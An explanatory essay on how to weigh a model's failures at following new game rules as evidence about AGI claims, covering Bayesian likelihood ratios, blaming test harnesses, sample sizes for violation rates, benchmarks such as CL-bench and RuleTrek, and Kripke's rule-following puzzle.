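The pattern that would count most against general intelligence is a model doing well at every task its training covered and badly at equally hard tasks it didn't cover, even after reading the rules and getting as much practice as people get. Such a model would have many skills but little ability to learn new ones. To look for this pattern, testers have to compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks of similar difficulty. People also do better at familiar tasks, so testers should measure how much performance falls on unfamiliar ones and whether practice restores it about as fast as it does for people.

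A weakness also counts for more if it appears in unrelated tasks. If a model ignores exceptions in board games, office procedures and card games, it probably has a general problem with exceptions. A weakness only in reading pictures would leave most rulebook tasks unaffected.

Some single gaps matter a great deal because many tasks depend on the missing ability. Long-term memory is one such ability, since a person who retained nothing from one day to the next would need help with almost any job. But a model that could never learn bridge, yet learned other card games easily, would have a puzzling but minor defect.

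On this evidence, the most damaging pattern fits the weaker current models better than the strongest ones. GPT-5 Mini improved by only 9.2 points with practice, and in one game it kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu without using feedback from earlier choices. Claude Opus 5 made a more human kind of mistake. In a game about running a haunted inn, it correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but assigned rooms so carelessly that a later guest had no safe room. In the next round, it kept rooms free for guests with the fewest safe options.

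## Work out how far the failure should change the estimate

A failure that survives the earlier checks makes it less likely that the system is an AGI. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use in odds form:

`odds after the failure = odds before the failure × likelihood ratio`

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% probability means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The prior odds, those before the failure, should reflect everything the evaluator already knew about the system, such as its results on other tests. The likelihood ratio is an AGI's probability of failing in this way divided by a non-AGI system's probability of doing so. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

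Statisticians call the two probabilities in this ratio likelihoods, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as unfortunate. The term makes a common mistake easier. A critic may hear that an AGI would fail a test 10% of the time and wrongly conclude that a system that failed has a 10% chance of being an AGI. The two probabilities are usually far from equal.

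### A worked example

This example and all its numbers are invented. A company claims that its new model is an AGI, meaning that it matches a typical skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. An evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is true. A tester gives the model the rulebook of an unfamiliar board game. The model fails the test if it breaks a rule again after being corrected. It moves a piece across a river, the referee explains that this is illegal, and four turns later it crosses the river again.

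The evaluator thinks that 90% of systems that are not AGIs would fail this test, but only 10% of AGIs would. The likelihood ratio is 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 0.11 gives odds of about 0.048, which is a probability of about 4.5%.

If there were 1,000 systems in the same position and 300 were AGIs, 30 of the AGIs would fail the test, and so would 630 of the other 700 systems. Only 30 of the 660 systems that failed, or about 4.5%, would be AGIs.

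Suppose the evaluator discovers that the harness deleted the referee's correction before the model's next turn. An AGI might then fail half the time. That makes 150 AGIs among 780 failing systems, so the estimate falls only to about 19%. Other systems would also fail more often without the correction, but they already fail 90% of the time. If that rose to 95%, the estimate would be about 18%.

Or suppose the harness worked properly, but most people who try the game also cross the river again after a correction, perhaps because the river looks like a road on the board. An AGI about as reliable as a typical adult might then fail 80% of the time. The estimate falls to about 28%, so the failure barely changes it.

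Often the evaluator can't be sure whether the harness deleted the correction. If there is a one-in-four chance that it did, an AGI's overall chance of failing is 20% (three quarters of 10% plus a quarter of 50%), and the estimate falls to about 9%.

### Why other systems' failures matter

How far the failure should change the estimate depends partly on how often other systems fail. Without that rate, we can't conclude that a system is probably not an AGI just because an AGI would probably have followed the rule and this system didn't. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober explains why this kind of argument is invalid. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts at random from a normal deck is only 1 in 52, but drawing it is no reason to think the deck is abnormal.

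An observation can support a hypothesis even if the hypothesis makes it improbable. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a valet fetches one of two urns. In the first urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the second 0.0001% are. Drawing a white ball is improbable from either urn, but it is 20,000 times more probable from the first, so it is strong evidence that the valet brought that one.

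Failing a rulebook test could be evidence for AGI in the same way. In the game farmers, for example, language models let players keep goods that the flawed written rules take away. A general intelligence might make this mistake more often than a simple program that applies every rule literally. If AGIs failed 10% of the time and other systems only 5%, a failure would raise the evaluator's estimate from 30% to about 46%.

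Sober makes an exception for a hypothesis that completely rules out an observation. For critics who hold that an AGI never breaks a clear rule, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is zero, so a single violation reduces the estimate to zero, whatever it was before.

### What a pass would show

If a pass would raise the estimate, a failure must lower it, because the estimate before the test is a weighted average of the two possible estimates afterwards. In the first version of the example, the model had a 34% chance of passing. A pass would have raised the estimate to about 79%, a failure lowered it to 4.5%, and the weighted average of the two is 30%. A failure is an absence of evidence for AGI, so this reasoning contradicts the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The economics site Econlib quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to that saying.

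How far a failure lowers the estimate depends on how likely an AGI was to pass. Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) uses the search for fossils intermediate between two species as its main example. Finding such a fossil would be good evidence that the species share an ancestor, but fossils form so rarely that failing to find one is only weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

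Failing a very hard test should also lower the estimate only slightly. Most people would fail the Gardner test, for example, because it demands immediate mastery. Suppose 20% of AGIs would pass such a test and only 1% of other systems would. A pass would raise the estimate from 30% to about 90%, but a failure would lower it only to about 26%.

Passing an easy test, by contrast, is weak evidence of AGI. If 90% of AGIs and 80% of other systems would pass, a pass raises the estimate only to about 33%, while a failure lowers it to about 18%. A pass is strong evidence only if systems that are not AGIs rarely pass. Legal play alone is therefore weak evidence, since general game-playing programs manage it without being AGIs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the same reasoning to grammar tests, where a high score doesn't establish that a model knows the grammar unless researchers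 have ruled out shallow shortcuts.

### When two failures count as one

If the model fails a second, independent test of the same kind, the evaluator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio again. If an AGI would have a 10% chance of failing each test and a non-AGI a 90% chance, two failures lower the estimate from 30% to 4.5% and then to about 0.5%. The tests are independent in the required sense if failing one doesn't make the model any more likely to fail the other, both when we assume it is an AGI and when we assume it isn't.

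Reported failures often aren't independent. If the harness deletes every correction, an AGI that fails one game because of it will probably fail the next for the same reason. If a shared cause makes every later failure certain whether or not the system is an AGI, those failures have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate stays at 4.5% however many games the tester adds. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in every game, so the model's low scores on different games were far from independent.

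Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose half of an AGI's failures come from a recurring fault in the harness, and the rest are one-off slips. An AGI that has failed once then has roughly a 50% chance of failing again. If other systems still fail 90% of the time, the second failure lowers the estimate from 4.5% to about 2.6%.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that evidence can look stronger than it is when studies reuse the same test items, scoring method or family of models. Reynolds notes that twenty outputs from one version of a model are not results from twenty systems. Likewise, the model's repeated attempts to train units in occupied cities in hexfolk are good evidence of that problem, but much weaker evidence that it would break the rules of another game. A critic would learn more from one failure with a different rulebook, harness and referee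 program.

### Deciding what to blame

The evaluator in the example had to consider the harness because no test checks a claim about AGI in isolation. The prediction that an AGI would stop crossing the river also assumes that the rulebook was clear, the model received the correction and the referee read its moves properly. If the prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be false, rather than the claim that the model is an AGI. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who raised it for physics, and W. V. Quine, who extended it to all beliefs about the world. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) quotes Duhem's remark that when a prediction based on several hypotheses fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

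When a theory's prediction fails, the fault sometimes lies in another assumption. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and calculated that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit. When a defender blames a model's failure on the harness, someone likewise has to check whether the harness was at fault.

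Gershman, a psychologist, gives a formula for dividing the blame, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *p* be the probability that the system is an AGI and *f* the probability that the test was fair, assuming the two are unrelated:

`new estimate of AGI = p × (1 − f) / (1 − p × f)`

Under the formula, an AGI never fails a fair test, and failure is certain in every other case. With *p* at 30% and *f* at 90%, the result is about 4.1%, slightly below the 4.5% in the worked example, where 10% of the systems that were not AGIs passed.

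The formula also explains why a failure can leave two reasonable people further apart. Suppose a defender is 90% sure that the system is an AGI but only 50% sure that the test was fair. After the failure, she should be about 82% sure that the system is an AGI and about 9% sure that the test was fair. A critic who starts at 10% for the system and 90% for the test should end at about 1% for the system. Someone who starts 90% sure of both should end about 47% sure of each. Gershman argues that people who protect a favourite theory by blaming something else may therefore be reasoning correctly from their earlier beliefs, though he doesn't deny that motivated reasoning exists.

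The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that this kind of answer doesn't solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame, even though scientists regularly do solve it. Mayo has a point, because the defender's 82% depends on what the defender believed before the test, and the formula can't show whether the harness really lost the correction, but the log could. If the log shows that the model received the correction, *f* rises for both people, and if *f* reaches 99%, the defender's estimate falls to about 8%.

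The assumptions also need independent support before anyone relies on an improbable result. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse Lucia de B* makes this argument about a court case in which an expert calculated how likely it was that so many medical incidents would happen during one nurse's shifts by chance. His calculation relied on assumptions that went far beyond the question of her guilt. Without separate evidence for those assumptions, a tiny probability might only show that some of them were wrong.

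One assumption to check is that the way researchers question a language model shows what it can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which a model may do worse when researchers ask it whether a sentence is grammatical than when they compare the probabilities it assigns to correct and incorrect sentences.

However, an evaluator doesn't have to prove that every part of the test was perfect. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that background assumptions in science work as tools that we should judge by their reliability, not as premises that have to be true. A harness that occasionally garbles a move can still be reliable enough to detect a model that crosses the river in every game.

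### Three different conclusions

The calculations above apply only to the system that the tester examined. Critics sometimes conclude from a failure at new rules that the system is not an AGI, then that systems of its kind can never become one, and finally that AGI is far off. The last two conclusions need different evidence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models can eventually become AGIs. This year's model might fail the river test 85% of the time if they can, because its developers haven't reached AGI yet, and 95% of the time if they can't. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 0.89, so the failure lowers the estimate only from 50% to about 47%. The same failure could lower the estimate for this particular model to 4.5%.

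A critic who argues that a kind of system can never become an AGI needs to identify a cause of failure that comes from the design itself and that better training, larger models and fair tools would not remove. Marcus proposes one such cause, that language models lack stable models of the world. His case would be stronger if the same failure persisted through several generations of models while their other abilities improved. A low score at one time is much weaker evidence, because scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026.

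In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue for a still broader claim, that no machine will ever be an AGI. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, so past data don't reliably predict what it will do next. To reproduce a system, a program needs an adequate mathematical model of it, and they think nobody can make one for a system like this.

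Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't depend on any failed test. They say that even the serious flaws in popular AI benchmarks don't vindicate it, because those flaws are specific to certain tests, while their claim covers every possible machine. For the same reason, an illegal move by one model doesn't prove their conclusion. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't handle anything that wasn't in their training. High scores on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games seem to count against that prediction, although the games are much simpler than the open-ended environments Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

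The claim that AGI is far off also depends on how fast research moves and what other methods are available. Suppose someone thinks language models have a 50% chance of being able to become AGIs, and a 40% chance of doing so within ten years if they can. Suppose they also give other methods an independent 15% chance over the same period. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is then 32%. Lowering the 50% to 47% because of the river test lowers the total to about 31%. Even if this person became certain that language models could never become AGIs, the chance would still be 15%. Togelius and his co-authors infer from AI's trouble with new video games that AGI remains far away. To support that conclusion, they also need evidence about the speed of progress.

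Reynolds explains how such arguments can go wrong even if every study in them is sound. In one of his invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts by a different system that searches for its own sources. Neither study measured how often the search misses an important case, so the finished work may seem safer than it is. If the search misses one 20% of the time and nobody checks for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos will be seriously defective. An argument about "following new rules" can have a similar gap if the phrase means remembering a river in the test but learning any unfamiliar procedure in the conclusion.

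### Which numbers are guesses

All three inputs to the calculation involve guesswork. The hardest to measure is how often an AGI would fail, because there is no undisputed AGI to test. People are the best substitute, so their failure rate under the same conditions is a reasonable starting point, at least if the definition of AGI requires human-level reliability.

Testers can measure how often other systems fail, but they have to choose which systems to test. Sober raises a similar difficulty about the claim that an intelligent designer made the eye, because possible designers would have had different aims and abilities, and we would have to average over all of them. "Not an AGI" is just as broad, covering a pocket calculator, a game-playing program that never breaks a rule, and a model that falls barely short of AGI. If the system under test writes good software and passes professional exams,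 the relevant comparison is with other strong models, which may fail much less than 90% of the time.

The prior depends on the definition of AGI and on the evaluator's reading of all the other evidence. It can matter more than anything in the test. The table gives the estimate after one failure if other systems fail 90% of the time:

| Estimate before the test | AGI would fail 10% of the time | AGI would fail 50% of the time | AGI would fail 80% of the time |
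|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 45.5% | 57.1% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

An evaluator should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately from the prior, so that readers who started with a different estimate can apply it themselves. The evaluator should also give a plausible low and high value for each guess. If an AGI would fail between 10% and 50% of the time, and other systems between 70% and 95%, the failure is between 1.4 and 9.5 times as probable for a non-AGI system. The estimate then falls from 30% to between 4% and 23%. If the prior could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the final range is 1% to 42%. Reporting only "4.5%" would suggest far more precision than the evidence allows.

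Reynolds also advises against reducing mixed evidence to a single score, so the evaluator should separately list any doubts the range leaves out, such as whether one board game represents unfamiliar rules in general.

Trying each guess at both ends of its range shows which one most needs better evidence. In the worked example, raising the failure rate of other systems from 70% to 95% lowers the final estimate only from about 6% to 4%, while raising the failure rate of an AGI from 10% to 50% increases it from 4.5% to 19%. The AGI failure rate matters more here, so the evaluator would learn more from watching fifty people play the river game than from running it on fifty more models.

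## Design a test of rule-following that could settle the question

Most of the numbers in the river example were guesses because nobody had planned to measure them. A better test would measure how often people and other AI systems break new rules, and would exclude familiar rules and harness faults in advance.

### The specification

1. Write the rules after the models' training ends, and keep them secret. Otherwise a model may succeed from memory. Testing a company's model usually means sending the company the rulebook, so testers should run all the models within a few days and never reuse a rulebook. They can publish a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand, so that others can check later that nobody changed the rules.
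2. Use ordinary language, so that the system has to interpret the rules itself. A few readers should explain each rule back to its writers before the test, and the writers should reword any rule that two readers understand differently.
3. Write several versions of each rulebook, as ICLWorld does for its tasks, and make some moves legal in one version and illegal in another to catch players who act out of habit.
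4. Run a no-rule control, to find out how often players move legally just by guessing.
5. Score understanding, compliance and play separately. Testers should ask about the rules in a separate conversation, as in ICLWorld, count the games that contain a violation, and measure play by results against a fixed opponent.
6. Test people under the same conditions. They should be ordinary adults who have just read the rulebook, with the same view of the board and the same notes and corrections as the model. Their violation rate stands in for an AGI's.
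7. Test each system with and without tools, because a claim of AGI may be about the complete product or about the language model alone.
8. Fix the definition of AGI and the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise a defender can lower the mark after a failure, and a critic can raise it after a pass. Lucca registered hexfolk's questions and expected answers in advance, so readers can see which predictions failed.

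### Perfection or the human error rate

The Gardner test requires perfect compliance, but no number of games can show that a system never breaks a rule. A test can only put an upper limit on how often it does.

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of breaking a rule in any one game, and the games are independent. Its chance of finishing *n* games without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit:

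`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

If the system breaks no rule in 300 games, the tester can be 95% confident that its true violation rate per game is below about 1%. After 3,000 games without a violation, the limit is about 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of games. The 95% means that a system with a violation rate above the limit would break a rule at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

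Short tests give imprecise estimates. Lucca's two small language models each lost all 50 games against a player that followed a short list of priorities, yet the interval Lucca reports includes true win rates of up to 7.1%. The formula above gives a slightly lower figure, 5.8%, because it sets only an upper limit, not a lower one as well.

The games also have to be independent. Suppose a system plays ten games with each of thirty rulebooks, and a rule that confuses it in one game would confuse it in all ten. The 300 games then amount to only thirty trials, and the upper limit on the violation rate after a perfect score is 9.5%. For the same reason, 300 legal moves from a handful of games don't establish that the violation rate is below 1% per move.

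If AGI is defined by human-level reliability, the test also can't sensibly require a perfect record, because almost every human would fail it. If a typical adult breaks a rule in 2% of games, they would have only a 0.2% chance of playing 300 games without a violation (0.98^300).

The pass mark should therefore be based on the human error rate, with some allowance for luck. Suppose people break a rule in 5% of games, or 15 games in 300. If the test allows violations in at most 15 games, a system as reliable as people will still fail about 43% of the time. If the limit is 21 games, that system will pass about 95% of the time, while a system that breaks a rule twice as often as people will pass only about 5% of the time.

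A test of 50 games can't separate these two systems nearly as well. If the test allowed violations in up to five games, the first system would pass 96% of the time, but the second would pass 62% of the time. Measuring the human rate also takes a large sample. If fifty people played one game each and none of them broke a rule, their true rate could still be nearly 6%.

### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide whether a system is unreliable at every task or unable to do certain ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that helps distinguish the two. In the test, a model acts as a customer service agent and talks to a customer played by another language model. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the tasks involve an airline and an online shop, and each comes with policy rules on which actions are allowed. After the conversation,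 a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

The measure, pass^k, is the chance that a system succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task more than *k* times and calculates the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. For example, if a system succeeds in nine of ten attempts, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%.

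Suppose two systems both succeed half the time. One has a 50% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.4%. The other always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, so its pass^8 is 50%. The second pattern is more useful to a critic, because the tasks that the system always fails point to particular rules it can't follow.

People need to be tested the same way, because pass^k falls quickly as k grows for anyone who makes occasional mistakes. A person who succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 66%.

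### CL-bench

Two benchmarks from 2026 already apply parts of the specification to written rules. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from material that was not in their training text. Experts wrote 500 documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents include the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language and the rules of invented games. In 566 of the tasks, models have to apply a system of rules.

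The tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, both overall and on the tasks that involved rule systems. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so the successes are good evidence that models used the documents.

These scores probably understate how well the models followed individual requirements. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would meet all of them about 17% of the time. Many requirements also concern facts, calculations, completeness or format, and 35% of GPT-5.1's failures included a format error.

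In one failed task, Gemini 3 Pro obeyed one rule but ignored another. A user asked it to arrange an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material using a command that would bypass the safety checks. The manual contained no such command, and the model correctly refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it. The model met two of the four requirements and scored zero for the task.

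A strict score is unfair if the requirements aren't in the document. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports a check of 17,502 requirements for answers. Researchers traced 95.5% of them to the task or its document and found that 0.4% could not be derived from either. The excerpts for the rest were too short to judge. Hidden requirements therefore explain few of the failures.

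Dou and colleagues did not test people, because the experts who wrote the documents already knew the answers and other people might lack the background to understand the documents. They suggest giving newcomers to a field as much time to study as the model gets. Games avoid much of this difficulty because an ordinary adult can learn one without professional training.

The published scores, from February 2026, are weak evidence about the strongest current systems because the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Later scores need more caution because Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* gives the download location for the tasks and their scoring requirements, so a developer could train a model on them, even by accident.

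Writing each document and its tasks took experts about 20 hours. At that rate, 300 rulebooks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and 3,000 rulebooks would take about thirty years. Language models can write rulebooks with much less human work, as they did for gg-bench, but people would still have to check that the games were clear and unlike existing ones.

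### RuleTrek

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on existing rules. The benchmark has 240 problems about tax, government purchasing, computer security, software policies, a database program and games. The rules, including those of *Dungeons & Dragons*, come from public documents. GPT-6 Astra helped build a scenario for each problem, with the facts spread over several files, and people checked the results.

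In the first of three tests, a model has to find the rules that apply and work out how they depend on one another. In the second, it is given the correct rules and has to apply them. In the third, it has to both find the rules and apply them. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average on each test, with 62.5%, 60.4% and 55.3% respectively. The other models scored between 27.0% and 51.3% on the third test.

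On the second and third tests, a wrong answer scores zero and a right answer earns a score for the quality of its reasoning, so these percentages are not the share of problems solved. Another language model assigns the scores. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges, though less well than the judges agreed with each other.

The results also varied greatly by subject. On the combined test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.9% for tax and 72.0% for games, but 26.9% for purchasing and 25.5% for the database program. A critic who quoted only the database score would mislead readers about how the model handles game rules.

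Yuan and colleagues found that 54.9% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on the combined test began with choosing the wrong rules. If that had been the only obstacle in those cases, giving the model the correct rules might have raised its score by as much as 25 points, but it scored only about five points higher with them. Many of the failed runs would probably have gone wrong later anyway, because applying the rules is also difficult.

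State tracking also caused errors. In one game scenario, a magical ward protected a character once and then disappeared. Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule but answered incorrectly because it treated the ward as still active. GPT-6.1 Sol tracked the ward correctly.

The models' average score on the combined test also fell when problems involved more rules, from 76.5% with at most three rules to 23.6% with fourteen or more. A rulebook test should therefore include both short and long rulebooks, with separate results for each.

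Two reviewers independently solved every problem while checking the benchmark. They found faults in 56 of the 240 problems on the first review, and the researchers corrected these before testing the models. People can therefore solve the problems, but the review did not measure how often an ordinary adult would solve them in the 30 minutes the models had.

### How existing tests compare

None of these tests meets the whole specification:

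| Test | New and secret rules | Ordinary language | Several versions | No-rule control | Separate scores | People, matched conditions | With and without tools | Definition and pass mark fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner test (proposed) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| gg-bench | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LudoBench (tabletop games) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
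| hexfolk | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| ICLWorld | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No stated rules | No | Does not apply | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| CL-bench | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RuleTrek | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Most of the "Partly" marks for new and secret rules mean that the rules were new but are now public. The Gardner test gets the same mark because some of its proposed games are well known. It also sets a passing score, but it requires perfection, which doesn't match a human-level definition of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 gets a "Yes" because it has unpublished games.

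ICLWorld has the best controls for checking that a model used the rules. Liu and colleagues had a person complete every version of every task, but only to confirm that it was possible. ARC-AGI-3 has much better human data but doesn't state its rules. A new test could combine ICLWorld's rule versions and controls with ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games and large group of human players.

### Plus and quus

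Even a perfect score on such a test would leave a philosophical problem. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

- If both numbers are below 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

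Every sum she has ever done fits both operations, so her past answers can't show which one she meant. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her past makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant.

A system's test record has the same limitation. If no game reached turn 60, three hundred games without a rule violation fit the hypothesis that the system follows the rules, but they also fit the hypothesis that it follows them only until turn 60. Stating the rules in the prompt doesn't remove the problem, because the sceptic can ask how the system understands the words in them.

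*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models and considers several replies. One is that a speaker means plus because she is disposed to give the sum in new cases. The sceptic can then ask how anyone knows that she is disposed to follow plus rather than quus. Kripke himself answers that a community decides which uses are correct and corrects people who depart from them.

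Barman and colleagues think this answer helps people more than models, because people can still be corrected, while a model in a test faces a fixed set of judgments. The difference is smaller if a referee corrects the model during play and then gives it new cases. Since the sceptic's problem also applies to people, it can't by itself show that people follow rules and machines don't.

In another of their experiments, the prompt stated the rule. Models had to add two numbers by a fixed procedure, recording every step: add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model, got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers but 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero.

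Accumulated small errors explain much of Qwen's decline. Numbers with 35 digits require seven times as many steps as numbers with five, so a 90% success rate with five digits would fall to about 48% with 35 (0.9^7). Llama's success rate fell far below the 25% that the same calculation predicts, so Llama probably had more serious difficulty with long numbers.

Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. In the other 66, the model reached the right total without correctly carrying out the stated procedure, which it didn't need because it already knew how to add. A rulebook test can prevent a model from getting the right answer this way by using rules that lead to a different answer from any familiar method.

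None of the ten models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages don't establish how well current systems would do. The results still show why a tester should check a model's intermediate moves as well as its final answer.

### Legal moves without a coherent model of the rules

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a simple example of legal play without knowledge of the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

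They found a less obvious case in models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and one model found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed maps from the models' directions, the maps contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Random mistakes didn't explain this. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

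Some of the models also failed when the route changed. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Keyon Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. But a model trained on random routes still gave valid directions 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random detours, even though its map was also incoherent. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always lead to mistakes, at least if training covered enough unusual situations.

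Vafa and colleagues measured coherence with two comparisons. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should identify the continuations that are legal after only one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set of seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on the first comparison, so incoherence was not limited to models trained on taxi routes.

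These scores depend on how researchers define what a model "allows". For the taxi models, they counted any turn to which the model gave a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't rely on such a sensitive threshold. It also cites earlier research arguing that models trained on chess games do form a consistent picture of the board. The taxi study gives some support to Marcus's claim that language models lack stable models of the world, but the claim remains in dispute.

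In a rulebook test, the tester can reach the same position by two different orders of moves, hide the board, and compare the legal moves the system lists each time. The tester can also force the game into positions that a sensible player would rarely reach, where a system that plays legally only in ordinary games is likely to make mistakes.

### How much confidence a pass can justify

The practical reply to Kripke is that confidence short of proof is enough. People trust an accountant who has added correctly for years without proving that she doesn't mean quus. Testers can likewise become more confident that a system follows rules as it passes tests in more varied conditions.

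Each test can also rule out particular alternatives. If a tester suspects that a system follows the rules only until turn 60, some games should last a hundred turns. If the system may ignore exceptions near the end of a long rulebook, the tester should put important exceptions there. No test can cover every alternative, but testers can cover the plausible ones that would matter in use.

Barman and colleagues would object that success within the tested range doesn't justify assuming the pattern continues beyond it, and they are right that statistics alone can't justify this. The 1% limit after 300 clean games applies only to games like those in the test, so a system that passes with 30-rule games might still fail with 250 rules. Confidence about longer rulebooks requires another reason, such as evidence that errors don't increase as the number of rules grows.

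We make similar assumptions about people, but we have much more experience of how human errors change with difficulty. A model can fail where people wouldn't, as the taxi models did after a few detours. Testers should therefore be more careful about extending a model's results to new conditions than they would be with a person's.

### Which results would count

The test would support AGI most strongly if the system broke the rules no more often than people do across hundreds of secret rulebooks, including long ones and versions of familiar games with conflicting rules. The system would also have to handle unusual positions and do much worse when it isn't given the rules. How much a pass raises the estimated probability that the system is an AGI depends on how often systems that are not AGIs also pass. A pass would be weaker evidence under an economic definition of AGI than under one based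 on skill acquisition.

The strongest evidence against AGI would be that a system can state a short, clear rule but keeps breaking it after being corrected. The system would have its usual tools, and the failure would recur in several unrelated games where people rarely make the same mistake. This result would refute the claim that the system is AGI if the definition fixed beforehand requires human-level compliance. If the definition is broader and tolerates gaps, the result would make the claim less likely without ruling it out.

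Other results would not be evidence either way. A system might break a rule about as often as people do, lose while playing legally, or fail because the referee program could not read its moves. Success would be weak evidence if the system did equally well without being given the rules. A small test might also be unable to distinguish the human violation rate from twice that rate, in which case the tester would need more rulebooks.
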